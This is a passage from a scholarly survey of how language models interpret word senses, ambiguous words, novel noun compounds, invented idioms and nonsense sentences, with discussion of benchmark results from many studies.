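Cruz and Aji instead added sense vectors alongside the original model and left the rest unchanged, and its predictions stayed as good as before. The added vectors for "article" included one close to "published" and another close to "ruling" and "judiciary", roughly matching the senses "piece of writing" and "legal clause". So researchers can extract something like a list of senses from a model's vectors, even if the model doesn't use one.

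A vector that moves from government towards eminence shows that the model represents two uses differently, but not that it can apply the idea of a leading place to a coral reef or tell what an importer wants. Whether any such internal structure could amount to understanding is also disputed. Using the methods applied to Dallas, a researcher could find the features that make a model name a seat of government, then suppress them while it answers "What is the cheese capital of France?" and "What is the capital of France?" If the model could still answer "Poligny" but not "Paris", it would be using at least partly separate mechanisms for the two senses. If it lost both answers, it would be using some of the same mechanisms for both, and the word "cheese" would have to change which town it named.

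## How well do models pick out an established sense?

A vector for "capital" that changes with the context is useful only if it matches the right sense. Long before such vectors existed, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no computer could reliably choose the right sense of a word.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, uses the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy finding his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and anyone who knows English thinks of the enclosure at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to pick that meaning.

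Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a word's meaning becomes clear to a reader who can see enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for intelligent readers, who know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. He also compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences contain the same words, so a program that takes "pen" to mean a writing pen whenever "inkstand" appears gets the second one wrong.

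When colleagues proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge, Bar-Hillel said it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in a sense, because they can infer them when needed. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. Nobody had a serious plan for making a machine make these inferences. Masterman (1959), replying to an earlier version of the argument, argued that fully automatic translation was feasible if people would accept "reasonably idiomatic" results.

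Language models now learn from text that includes whole encyclopedias. In *Language models imply world models* (2026), a blogger at The Universe of Discourse asked Anthropic's model Claude about the box in the pen. Claude chose a playpen or animal pen, "since a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen". The blogger also asked about "what suit was the king", which Claude took to be about playing cards. But the pen example is famous, and Claude may have learned the answer from discussions of it. A better test would be a new sentence that depends on size, such as "The bat was in the matchbox", where only the animal would fit.

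### Choosing from a dictionary

Measuring how often a model is right takes more than a single conversation, so researchers use word sense disambiguation, a task in which a program reads a word in context and picks its sense from a dictionary's list. The list usually comes from WordNet, a large database of English words and their senses. In one test item, a village's ancient church "stands amid the fields". WordNet lists 17 senses of "field", including an open plain, a battlefield and the correct one here, enclosed farmland.

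Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, most of whom work for the dictionary company Glite, tested 57 models on 4,861 such items. These are some of the results:

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common sense | 61.6% |
| ConSeC, a specialised program from 2021 | 84.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% |
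| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% |

The differences among the top three are too small to rank them. The list of senses put the most common one first, which might have helped the models, so the researchers shuffled it for five of them. Always choosing the first option would then have been right only 25.2 per cent of the time, but the five models' scores fell by an average of 0.23 percentage points.

Part of the improvement over earlier results comes from better answer keys. The same GPT-5.5 answers score 85.4 per cent against the original key, 91.8 per cent against a corrected key from 2022 and 95.6 per cent against the new one. Philippov and colleagues made the new key by using a panel of programs to flag 363 suspicious labels, which three professional lexicographers then reviewed. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items.

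GPT-5.5 did most of the flagging, so the new key could favour it. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the flagging, gained nearly as much from the last correction (3.3 points, against 3.8 for GPT-5.5). The lexicographers also didn't know which sense any model had chosen, although the screen highlighted several plausible ones.

It is harder to say how well people do. In an earlier study that Philippov and colleagues cite, a human expert scored 91.25 per cent on 400 items and GPT-4o scored 82.5 per cent, but that study used the older key. A more direct comparison uses the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

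κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, so a score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On these difficult items, the lexicographers' average agreement with one another was 0.600, somewhat higher than their 0.549 agreement with the top three models.

A supplied list makes the task easier, because the model doesn't have to know which senses exist. But the list can lack the right sense. One writer wished that political leaders were "mute", meaning they would choose to keep quiet. WordNet's only sense for the adjective was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness, and all three lexicographers declined to choose it.

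### Same sense or different?

In another task, a model is given two sentences containing the same word and must judge whether the word has the same meaning in both. The model gets no list of senses, so it must also judge how much two uses must differ to count as different meanings. Suppose "club" refers to a social club in one sentence and to a body that makes administrative decisions in the other. The answer key has "same", because both are organised groups, but a model may answer "different".

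In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on both this task and ordinary sense selection. The models were older and smaller than the top scorers on the dictionary test. When they explained their reasoning before answering, they averaged 78.5 per cent on pairs with broad sense distinctions and 66.8 per cent on pairs with fine ones, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Giving them the list of senses raised these averages to 84.9 and 71.4 per cent.

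With the same list of broad senses, the models picked the right sense in a single sentence 92.7 per cent of the time. Comparing two uses requires a model to interpret two sentences, and if its mistakes are independent, it will get both right about 86 per cent of the time (0.927²). That accounts for most of the gap between 92.7 and 84.9, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that comparing two uses adds a difficulty of its own. The smallest Mistral model did have trouble with the comparison. Its score rose from 61.5 to 82.3 per cent when it picked a sense for each sentence separately and a program compared the two choices.

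The models called too many pairs different. On the broad distinctions, they recognised at least 93 per cent of the pairs with different meanings, but only 56 to 74 per cent of those with the same meaning, depending on the prompt. Human annotators examined 140 of the models' apparent errors on the fine distinctions and, after reading the model's explanation, judged the model correct in 76. The explanation may have persuaded them in some cases, but they found only 19 cases in which the model had misunderstood the word in one of the sentences. Most of these apparent errors therefore seem to be disagreements about where one sense ends and another begins.

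### Finding senses without a list

In word sense induction, a program must sort many uses of a word into groups, one for each sense, without a dictionary. Given ten sentences containing "capital", it might put eight about seats of government in one group and two about places prominent in some activity in another.

Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (*In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, 2025) argue that earlier tests contained unrealistically many ambiguous words. They drew nouns, verbs and adjectives at random from SemCor, a collection of English texts in which annotators have marked words with their WordNet senses, and took about 10,000 uses for each part of speech. They also included words with only one sense, because a program working on real text must discover which words are ambiguous.

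Their main measure, B-cubed F, combines two averages over all the uses of a word. For each use, precision (P) is the share of its group that has the same sense, and recall (R) is the share of all uses with that sense that are in its group. The score is:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

A program that puts all ten uses of "capital" in one group has a recall of 1. Its precision is 0.8 for each of the eight government uses and 0.2 for each of the two eminence uses, an average of 0.68. This gives an F of 0.81, although the program does not separate the two senses. A second program puts the two eminence uses in their own group but splits the government uses into two groups of four. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6, so its F is only 0.75.

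The study's scores, multiplied by 100, show the same effect:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| A separate group for every use | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 |
| PolyLM, a network designed to learn senses | 73.0 |
| One group per word | 73.6 |

In the final test, which used different words, putting all uses of a word in one group scored 74.4, while the best method without a dictionary scored 74.0. A method that used the online dictionary Wiktionary scored 76.0, but it relied on the kind of sense list that induction is supposed to do without.

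The models are partly to blame. The Llama models tended to stop following the task after about 300 examples, and all three language models sometimes asked for a list of senses or refused to sort the sentences. These models date from 2024, and the researchers asked them to sort the sentences in one step. Newer models might do better, particularly if they first wrote their own list of senses, which Mosolova and colleagues suggest trying.

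The results also depend on the measure. By normalised mutual information, which reflects how much can be learned about a use's sense from its group, PolyLM scored 33.6 and GPT-4o 29.2, both above the 28.1 for putting all of a word's uses in one group. Mosolova and colleagues prefer B-cubed F because normalised mutual information doesn't penalise a program for splitting one sense into several groups.

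That penalty is fair only if the answer key counts the senses correctly, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Philippov and colleagues had newer models relabel 226,036 words in SemCor, then retrained three older programs on the new labels. The programs improved by several points on separate tests, which suggests that the original labels contained many mistakes. Dictionaries also disagree about how many senses words have. For a sample of 100 words, WordNet listed 4.44 senses per word on average, while the distinctions in five professional dictionaries supported only 3.24.

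If a word doesn't have a definite number of senses, as Kilgarriff suspected, a program can't discover that number. It can still group the word's uses to suit a particular purpose, and a fairer test would state the purpose. The models' trouble with long lists of examples would still be a fault, whatever view of senses we take.

### Why close senses are hard to score

Homonyms are relatively easy to score, because in a sentence about a muddy river bank, "bank" is unlikely to mean a lender. Regular polysemy, in which many words vary in meaning in the same way, is harder. Philippov and colleagues discuss the sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." A study can be an investigation or the document that reports it, and "discovery" and "negotiation" show a similar pattern. In the original answer key, "study" meant the investigation. The lexicographers chose the document because the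 next sentence mentions "the report", but both senses fit, since the investigation and the document both focused on the microbe.

A single use of a word can carry two senses. In "The study took three years and runs to 200 pages", "study" means first an investigation and then a document, much as Nunberg's newspaper makes a decision and has a format. An answer key that allows one sense per word would have to mark one of two reasonable answers wrong. One of the lexicographers thought that two of WordNet's senses of "fundamental" fitted "fundamental insights" perfectly.

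Merging closely related senses removes many of these disputes. All three lexicographers agreed on 35.5 per cent of the 363 reviewed items when they used WordNet's senses, and on 63.1 per cent when they used Glite's broader ones. The top three models' average score on the hard items rose from 66.3 to 87.0 per cent, and their agreement with the experts (0.812) was about the same as the experts' agreement with one another (0.805).

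Merging senses cannot lower a score, so some improvement was inevitable. As a control, Philippov and colleagues merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes, which raised accuracy by only 9 to 10 points, about half as much. With three public lists of broader senses, which Glite didn't write, scores averaged 78 to 81 per cent. The models' remaining mistakes on the original list therefore largely involve distinctions that experts also disagree about.

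Another remedy is to stop asking for a single answer. A 2026 competition gave programs five-sentence stories containing a homonym and asked how plausible people would find a given sense, on a scale from 1 to 5. A program can therefore get credit for recognising that a story leaves both senses open. One team's entry, *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), used GPT-4o and reached a correlation of 0.731 with the human ratings.

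### Noticing more than one reading

Choosing the most likely sense of a word and recognizing that the word is ambiguous are different abilities. The AmbiEnt dataset, from 2023, tests whether models recognize ambiguity, using pairs of sentences. Suppose the first is "She walked to the bank" and the second is "She walked to a financial institution." The second follows from the first if "bank" means a financial institution but not if it means a riverbank, so the pair needs more than one label. The dataset also includes paraphrases that spell out the readings.

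*Correct-Detect* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mostly treated AmbiEnt items as having only one reading, detecting none of the ambiguous cases with one prompt and 21 per cent with another. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on AmbiEnt and on 1,529 new sentences, many of them variations on "The man saw the woman with the telescope." On the sentences that tested word senses, the models' average accuracy ranged from 27 to 49 per cent. One model, Gemma, called almost everything ambiguous, so a high detection rate alone would be misleading.

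A simple classifier could often predict from the models' internal vectors whether a telescope sentence was ambiguous, with accuracy above 90 per cent. The models may therefore contain information that they don't use in their answers. But the data consisted of only 142 variations of one sentence, and the classifier might have learned which nouns behave like "telescope".

No single dataset has replaced AmbiEnt, and later work has turned towards realistic user questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, asked ten models whether questions were ambiguous. Most recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When the models were just given the questions to answer, they rarely asked for clarification. Most of the ambiguity came from missing details, such as which year a question was about, rather than from word senses.

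A common way to detect ambiguity is to have a model rephrase a question several times and see whether the answers differ. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) points out that this can fail because the model may settle on one meaning as it rephrases. If it rephrases "Where is the nearest bank?" as "Where is the nearest branch?", it has already interpreted the question as being about money, so the answers will agree even though the original question is ambiguous. Altering the question without first interpreting it separated ambiguous questions from clear ones more reliably than rephrasing did.

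Somewhat newer models are still uneven at spotting ambiguity. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two other models looked for three ambiguities planted in each management task. All four were nearly perfect at finding inconsistent facts and imprecise definitions. They differed most on imprecise language, which DeepSeek struggled to find and GPT-5.1 often missed.

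### An easy item

By these standards, "the cheese capital of France" is an easy item. The senses of "capital" are very different, and the WordNet entry illustrates the eminence sense with "the crime capital of Italy", so a model can choose correctly by matching the form of the two phrases. With Glite's broader senses, the best models were right on about 98.7 per cent of all items, so we should expect them to get this one right.

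A pair like Bar-Hillel's inkstand sentences would be more informative. "Poligny is the capital of cheese" uses "capital" in the eminence sense. "Cheese is the capital of Poligny" contains the same words, but cheese isn't a place, so "capital" has to mean something like wealth. A model that interprets both correctly must be using more than the fact that "cheese" appears near "capital".

Even then, choosing the eminence sense doesn't show the model has detected that the question has several reasonable answers. And for a new use such as "Polignied", no listed sense would be right, as with "mute", so the model would have to infer the meaning itself.

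## Can models interpret uses of words they have not met?

Dictionaries don't list the sense a listener needs when a host says that a guest "Polignied" all evening. To test whether language models can interpret such uses, researchers have mostly used noun compounds, because new ones are easy to invent and people often understand them immediately. Someone who has never heard of a chocolate crocodile will probably picture a crocodile-shaped piece of chocolate. More recent tests use invented idioms, words that have gained new senses, and sentences that seem to make no sense.

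### What a noun compound leaves out

In most English compounds, the second noun gives the kind of thing and the first narrows it down, so beef stew is a stew and stew beef is beef. The listener has to work out how the two nouns are related from what they know about the things named, as with "cheese knife" and "cheese sandwich".

Levi thought a short list of relations was enough. Her twelve relations come from nine predicates, which Lauer (1995) lists in *Designing Statistical Language Learners*: "in", "for", "from", "about", "cause", "have", "make", "use" and "be". There are twelve relations because "cause", "have" and "make" each work in two directions. An electricity station, for example, makes electricity. Levi treated compounds built on verbs, such as "truck driver", as a separate group with four more roles. If she was right, interpreting a new compound is much like picking a sense from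 a dictionary.

Downing's "apple-juice seat" is hard to fit into such a list, and so is her "bike girl", a girl who had left her bicycle in the vestibule. According to Lauer, most theories expect a compound to express a lasting or typical relation. For example, a sea mammal lives in the sea, so the phrase doesn't apply to a dog that has gone for a swim. But the seat had apple juice in front of it for only one meal, and the girl would soon collect her bicycle. In *On the creation and use of English compound nouns*, Downing (1977) argued that whether a new compound is appropriate depends on the speaker's use for it rather than on any general relation between the nouns, though she found some relations more common than others, including purpose, place, and part and whole.

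The chapter on compounds in ten Hacken's *Frameworks* (2016) takes a middle position, proposing thirteen basic relations that listeners can combine with what they know about what each thing is for. For example, a piano bench is a bench on which someone sits while playing the piano. "Sits" comes from the purpose of benches, "playing" from the purpose of pianos, and "while" from the list of basic relations. A listener could work this out without having heard the phrase before.

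The nouns in a compound don't always give enough information to interpret it, though. On a sign outside a nightclub, "club cover charge" means the price of getting in. On a tag in a golf shop, Lauer points out, the same words could mean the price of a cover for a golf club. A test that shows someone a compound on its own can therefore measure how well they find a likely link between two nouns, but not whether they can use the situation to find the right one.

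### GPT-3 and the stew skillet

In *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, Li, Carlson and Potts (2022) tested GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, on 38 compounds that the linguist Beth Levin and colleagues had invented for a study of people. Levin's group had found that the kind of information the first noun gives tends to depend on what the second noun names. When the second noun names an artefact (something people make), the first usually tells us how people make or use it, so a stew skillet is a skillet for cooking stew. When the second noun names a natural kind, such as a plant or an animal, the first usually gives an essential property, so a swamp squash is a squash that grows in swamps.

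Li and colleagues asked GPT-3 to explain each compound, using three kinds of prompt and four settings for how randomly the model chose its words. They sorted the resulting 456 explanations by the link each one expressed between the nouns, such as purpose or location. They then divided the compounds into four groups, according to whether each noun named an artefact or a natural kind, and compared how often GPT-3 and people used each link within each group. In the best setting, where the prompt included three compounds with people's explanations, the correlation between the two sets of frequencies was 0.93. In that setting, 5 per cent of GPT-3's explanations were unusable, compared with 18 per cent of people's.

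The high correlation means that GPT-3 used the same mixture of links as people did within each group, though not necessarily the same link for each compound. GPT-3 could have matched this mixture by using facts about particular words, such as that skillets are for cooking, without any general distinction between artefacts and natural kinds.

To separate these possibilities, Li and colleagues replaced the nouns with meaningless strings of letters and defined each string in the prompt. In one prompt, they explained "strawberry", "cookie" and "strawberry cookie" as an example, then defined one string as a tropical yellow fruit and another as a piece of furniture, and asked what the two meant together. They didn't mention artefacts or natural kinds, so the model had to infer which string named which kind of thing.

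About a third of GPT-3's explanations were unusable, even in the most reliable setting. In roughly 30 per cent of the unusable ones, GPT-3 had swapped the two nouns, as if a banana table were a kind of banana. Among the usable explanations, the correlation with people's answers fell to 0.105. Li and colleagues found no convincing evidence that GPT-3 generalised over kinds of thing rather than over particular words.

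That conclusion is fair, but the low correlation doesn't prove that GPT-3 relied only on particular words. Li and colleagues compared its answers about the meaningless strings with people's answers about ordinary compounds, because nobody had been tested on the strings. People might also struggle to explain a compound of two unpronounceable words. The example could have influenced them too, since a strawberry cookie is made with strawberries but furniture isn't usually made with fruit.

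### From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile

Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, first asked GPT-3 to paraphrase 110 existing compounds, such as "access road". Three people judged each paraphrase, and a majority accepted 96 per cent of GPT-3's paraphrases but only 65 per cent of those from T5, a smaller model. Automatic scoring had ranked T5 higher because its wording was closer to the reference answers.

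Coil and Shwartz then collected 105 rare or new compounds. Most were pairs of nouns that first appeared after 2000 in a large Google collection of text and were very rare in C4, a collection of web pages. The rest came from tweets. The researchers kept only the compounds for which they could think of a plausible meaning. Judges accepted 84 per cent of GPT-3's paraphrases of these compounds and 73 per cent of the paraphrases written by people.

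The human score is probably too low. Coil and Shwartz found that the judges had rejected some reasonable human paraphrases. They also paid the writers 12 cents per task, which gave them a reason to hurry, and writers who couldn't think of a good meaning lost money by skipping the compound. In an earlier experiment that Coil and Shwartz cite, people judged fairly quickly whether a new compound made sense but took longer to say what it meant. GPT-3 doesn't get tired or bored, so its lead may partly reflect the writers' working conditions.

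Some of GPT-3's mistakes looked like recitation. One of its answers for "chocolate crocodile" was "A large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa", which ignores the word "chocolate". To estimate how much GPT-3 was copying, Coil and Shwartz counted how many sequences of three, four or five words in its answers also appeared in C4. Between 34 and 94 per cent did, depending on the test, the length of the sequence and whether the answer was correct.

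Correct answers had more of these overlapping sequences than incorrect ones for existing compounds, but fewer for new ones. This suggests that copying helps when the web contains a definition but helps less when it doesn't. The effect was small, however. For existing compounds, 97 per cent of the overlapping sequences came from correct answers, but about 96 per cent of all the answers were correct. For new compounds, the figures were 80 and 84 per cent.

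Overlap is also a crude sign of copying. A person who explains a chocolate crocodile as "a crocodile made of chocolate" still has to choose the words "made of chocolate", even though they appear on many web pages. Coil and Shwartz conclude that GPT-3's success depends a lot on copied definitions. Their results support this better for existing compounds than for new ones, where the wording of correct answers often didn't appear in C4.

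### Can a model tell when a phrase makes no sense?

A model that finds a meaning for everything would do well on those tests, because the researchers chose compounds that people could interpret. The Two Word Test checks whether models also recognise pairs that people find meaningless. A researcher whose group developed it described the results in the Sun Journal. The group started with 1,789 pairs of nouns that people had already rated for how much sense they made, and removed those with middling ratings. The remaining pairs included meaningful phrases like "beach ball" and reversed ones like "ball beach". Both have the same grammar, so a model can't use it to tell them apart.

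The models rated many meaningless pairs too highly. People gave "cake apple" an average of about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, but every model gave it between 2 and 4, higher than 95 per cent of people would. Adding examples to the instructions helped slightly. The models improved when they only had to say whether a phrase made sense, but even the best, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, still did much worse than people.

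The models' ratings aren't absurd, however. "Stew beef" is ordinary English for beef that goes into a stew, so "cake apple" could mean an apple that goes into a cake. People rate the phrase low because English speakers don't use it. The test therefore measures how well models know which phrases people already accept, as well as how well they interpret new ones. This knowledge is useful in practice, because an assistant that receives an email meant for somebody else should say that the message doesn't make sense instead of inventing an interpretation and acting on it.

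GPT-3 is several generations older than the models that chose the right dictionary sense about 95 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from 2023 and 2024. Current models may therefore no longer swap the nouns in a compound or find sense in every pair. Studies from 2025 add some evidence about later models, but on different questions.

People tend to agree about whether a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf, even though the phrase "counterfeit scarf" doesn't appear in a large collection of text. They might decide by comparing the phrase with familiar ones, or by combining what they know about "counterfeit" and "scarf". *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) describes a program that relies on comparing phrases with others. On new phrases, the program did worse than the best language model from an earlier study, which suggests that the language model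 was combining the meanings of the two words. But the result doesn't rule out analogy, because the language model could have been making better comparisons than the program.

Georgiou (2025), in *Can AI mimic the human ability to define neologisms?*, gave 30 Greek speakers and ChatGPT 30 invented Greek words, each with three possible definitions and no context. For the ten compounds, ChatGPT chose the same definition as a given person 34 per cent of the time on average, which is about what guessing would produce. Agreement was higher for words formed by blending two words (52 per cent) or adding an ending (53 per cent).

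The people hardly agreed with one another either, scoring only 0.11 for compounds on a scale like Cohen's kappa, so ChatGPT had no clear human answer to match. Downing's account would predict this, since the people had no situation to help them choose. A better comparison would be to put each word in a short story that favoured one definition and check whether people and the model both chose it.

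### How can anyone know that a use is new?

A list of 10,000 nouns gives 100 million ordered pairs, most of which will be rare or absent even in a very large collection of text, so it is easy to find a pair that a model has probably never seen. It is harder to tell whether the model has seen something close enough to give it the answer. "Chocolate crocodile" may be missing from the training text, but "chocolate bunny" is not, and a model that has learned what chocolate animals are needs to generalize only slightly to interpret the new phrase.

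Researchers usually can't search a model's training text. Coil and Shwartz used C4 because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, but a phrase that was rare in C4 might still have been common in the text GPT-3 was trained on. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the training text included Levin's compounds and people's explanations of them, so they ran a second experiment with new compounds that shared no words with Levin's. GPT-3 again produced mostly usable explanations.

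Once researchers publish a paper about chocolate crocodiles, later models may also be trained on it. If a current model explains the phrase correctly, it may have worked out the meaning or learned it from the paper, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. Anyone repeating these tests on current models would need new compounds.

Whether a use is new also depends on the person. "Bocce ball" is familiar to people who play bocce, but someone who has only heard of the game can work out that it means a ball for playing it. To compare a person with a model fairly, a tester should choose a use that is new to both.

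### Winking at Pringles

In *Dancing with Deer*, Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) invented ten idioms so that GPT-4o would not have seen them in training. One was "to wink at Pringles", meaning to take a brief break from serious things for something fun or frivolous. They gave the model each idiom's definition and an example of its use, then asked what the idiom meant in a sentence that changed its form. In one sentence, a stressed speaker needs "to wink at a lot more than Pringles", which suggests a longer or more serious break than the original idiom does.

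GPT-4o interpreted all ten correctly. Another idiom, "booking a flight for Odysseus", means proposing an efficient technical solution that misses the point of the activity. In the test sentence, a teacher accuses students of trying to "teleport Odysseus" when they want to use AI to summarise a novel. GPT-4o explained that the plan would bypass the value of engaging with the book. A human annotator said the plan was too technical and complicated, and would probably fail. GPT-4o's answer is arguably closer to the definition.

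The definition in the prompt makes this easier than understanding "Polignied" at the dinner table. The host who hears that verb has to think of possible meanings and choose between them, and a definition removes most of the need for that. The comparison with people was still fair, because they received the same definitions, but neither they nor GPT-4o had to work out an idiom's basic meaning. Readers in Clark's experiment had to do more, because they read a story about what the invented Nancy King did and then worked out the phrase themselves.

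Researchers could test a model in a similar way by describing the dinner without defining the verb, then asking what "He Polignied all evening" meant. In a second version, they could leave out the lecture and have the guest fall asleep after the cheese. The model would be using the story if its answer changed with the guest's behaviour, but relying on what it associates with Poligny if it answered "lectured us about cheese" both times.

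Bonial and colleagues made their task harder by asking ten questions that each combined two of the idioms. GPT-4o answered seven correctly, and OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, answered six. Ten questions are too few to tell which model was better. GPT-4o's score is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

In one question, "drown the cables" meant overwhelming communication so that clarity is lost, and "dance with the deer" meant having a deep conversation about something one cares about. The question stated that clear instructions were all that anyone needed in order to dance with the deer. It then asked whether the people were likely to be dancing with different species of deer if the cables were dry. The researchers marked an answer as correct if the explanation was reasonable, whichever option it chose:

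| Who answered | Answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not enough information | Incorrect |
| o1 | No | Incorrect |
| Annotator 1 | Not enough information | Correct |
| Annotator 2 | No | Correct |
| Annotator 3 | Not enough information | Correct |

The explanations did differ. Annotator 2 reasoned that dry cables meant communication had not broken down, so the people should be able to talk deeply. The o1 model also interpreted dry cables as clear communication, but then treated it as a problem that the definitions didn't mention different species. It didn't interpret "different species" as people who fail to connect, although GPT-4o had made a similar interpretation in the easier test.

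Still, Bonial and colleagues call their experiments exploratory. Two of the three annotators found the question difficult, and two of the people answering were co-authors. The researchers also marked the answers. A repeat should use new questions, outside annotators, and markers who don't know which answers came from a model.

The researchers suggest that people did better because they could use a lifetime of experience with things like wet cables, while the models had learned only from text. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't test it. GPT-4o's answers also varied when the researchers reworded the prompts slightly, so some of its mistakes may have come from the phrasing rather than from a lack of experience. Testing the explanation would require questions that depend on physical experience and equally difficult ones that don't.

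### Working out a new sense from examples

A reader who meets a familiar word in a new sense usually gets examples rather than a definition. In *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models*, Fedorova, Kutuzov and colleagues (2025) gave models Finnish, Russian and German sentences that used a word in a new sense, and had them write a definition. The data came from a 2024 competition, which counted a sense as new if it occurred in texts from a later period but not in a dictionary covering an earlier one.

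Fedorova and colleagues trained three openly available models on pairs of definitions and example sentences. Each model wrote one definition for every example of a new sense. The researchers then converted the definitions into vectors, averaged them, and chose the definition closest to the average. They scored it by its similarity to a reference definition, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also checked small samples for definitions that were wrong, too broad or too narrow:

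| Language | Best earlier generative entry | Best new model | Aya-101 definitions with such problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 65.6 | 69.0 | 38% of 32 |
| Finnish | 67.5 | 67.8 | 73% of 30 |
| German | 65.2 | 66.0 | 54% of 26 |

The last column shows the largest of the three models, trained on the competition data and additional dictionary entries where both were available. Its similarity scores were better than those of the earlier entries in Russian and German and slightly worse in Finnish, but many of its definitions failed in all three languages. A definition can resemble the reference and still give the wrong meaning. For the German verb *abbauen*, which can mean to reduce something or to take something apart, the smallest model swapped the definitions of the two senses. Apart from a repeated word in one and faulty punctuation in the other, both definitions described real senses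 of the verb, so a reader who saw only the definitions might not have noticed the swap.

Although the older dictionaries didn't include these senses, the models may have already learned them. The researchers say the Russian test set was probably in the original models' training data, because it came from Wiktionary. They removed the test words from the dictionary data they used for additional training, but couldn't remove what the models had already learned. The models' definitions were very different from the reference ones, so they probably weren't reproduced from memory. But the models could still have learned the senses from other text, and the test can't show whether they did that or worked the senses out from the examples.

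### Making sense of nonsense

Someone who overhears "apple-juice seat" without seeing the table can try to imagine a situation where the phrase would be useful. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) asked two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, to do the same for 200 strange sentences. The sentences came from five research collections of implausible or meaningless English.

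For the sentence "The thunderstorm runs the portrait", Llama wrote a context in which flashes of lightning made the objects in a portrait appear to run. Phi's context was a fantasy world in which storms bring objects to life. Sixteen people rated how much sense the sentences made on a scale from 1 to 7, first alone and then with a context. Both people who rated this sentence gave it 1 on its own, and the rating rose to 6 with either model's context.

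Across all the sentences, the average rating rose from about 3.9 to 5.3 with Phi's contexts and 5.4 with Llama's. Phi's contexts raised the rating 73 per cent of the time and Llama's 76 per cent. Neither model could write a context that made sense of "The posterity conducts the origin."

The raters agreed only weakly with one another, and no one rated the sentences with an irrelevant context for comparison. Some of the increase could come from raters expecting a context to help, or from having longer to think. The contexts also varied in how closely they related to the sentence. Of the 400 contexts, 171 gave a specific setting and 78 used fantasy. A fantasy world can make almost anything happen, so it is weak evidence that a model has interpreted the words. The lightning in Llama's context is better evidence, because it explains how a storm could make a portrait seem to run.

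A few of the model's contexts included made-up facts about English. One described "Small bush wins no more" as a common expression among poker players. The researchers found no online examples of many such expressions. A reader who trusted the model would wrongly believe that poker players use the phrase.

The models in the Two Word Test found too much sense in meaningless phrases, but Phi and Llama gave the strange sentences lower scores than people did when no context was provided. Even so, the two models could often invent a context that made the same sentences sensible. Olsen and Padó suggest that the people may have been more inclined to imagine situations because they had already seen contexts for other sentences. How strict a model appears may therefore depend on the task as much as on its grasp of the words.

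### Coining words

Speakers also have to make up new uses. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, gave the same test to 24 students and 20 language models. Four of the models took it a second time with settings that made their answers more random, making 24 model runs. The test had eight tasks, such as inventing a word for a person who relies completely on chatbots, or a metaphorical name for angry small dogs. Each student and each model run gave 48 answers, 2,304 in total.

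A scoring program based partly on GPT-4 rated the answers for originality, detail, and how much each participant's answers differed from one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.52 and the students 0.48. The difference was small but statistically significant, and largest for originality. The best model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 0.64, and the best student 0.56.

The students were young people studying English as a foreign language, so native speakers might have done better. A scoring program built on a language model might also give higher scores to the kind of answer that language models produce. When Dinu and colleagues instead measured how much each participant's answers differed from everyone else's, 15 of the 24 most distinctive participants were students. The most distinctive, a student who had invented "LLMoron" for the chatbot user, ranked only in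 the middle of the students by overall score.

The researchers noticed that models tended to combine words by regular rules, as in "botdependent", while students broke the rules more often, as in "scrollish". Some students called the small dogs "electrocuted hotdogs", and models offered phrases like "pocket-size volcanoes".

None of this measures whether anyone would understand the new words. When the host says "Polignied", she chooses a verb that her partner can work out, and her partner might not have understood a more original word. A test closer to conversation would have some participants invent words for a listener who knows certain facts, then ask that listener what each word means.

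## Do models carry a concept into unfamiliar domains?

Explaining an invented idiom requires a model to understand a new use of words in a familiar world. "The cleaning capital of the reef" instead uses a familiar word, "capital", in a domain where hardly anyone has used it. Nobody has written down which place that is, so to find it in a table of visits by fish, a model needs the concept of a capital as well as knowledge of how people use the word.

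French cheese is too familiar a subject to show whether a model is applying a concept or recalling examples, so researchers have looked for subjects with few examples. They have used coloured squares to represent gravity, shuffled the alphabet, and set physics problems in conditions where the usual formula fails.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

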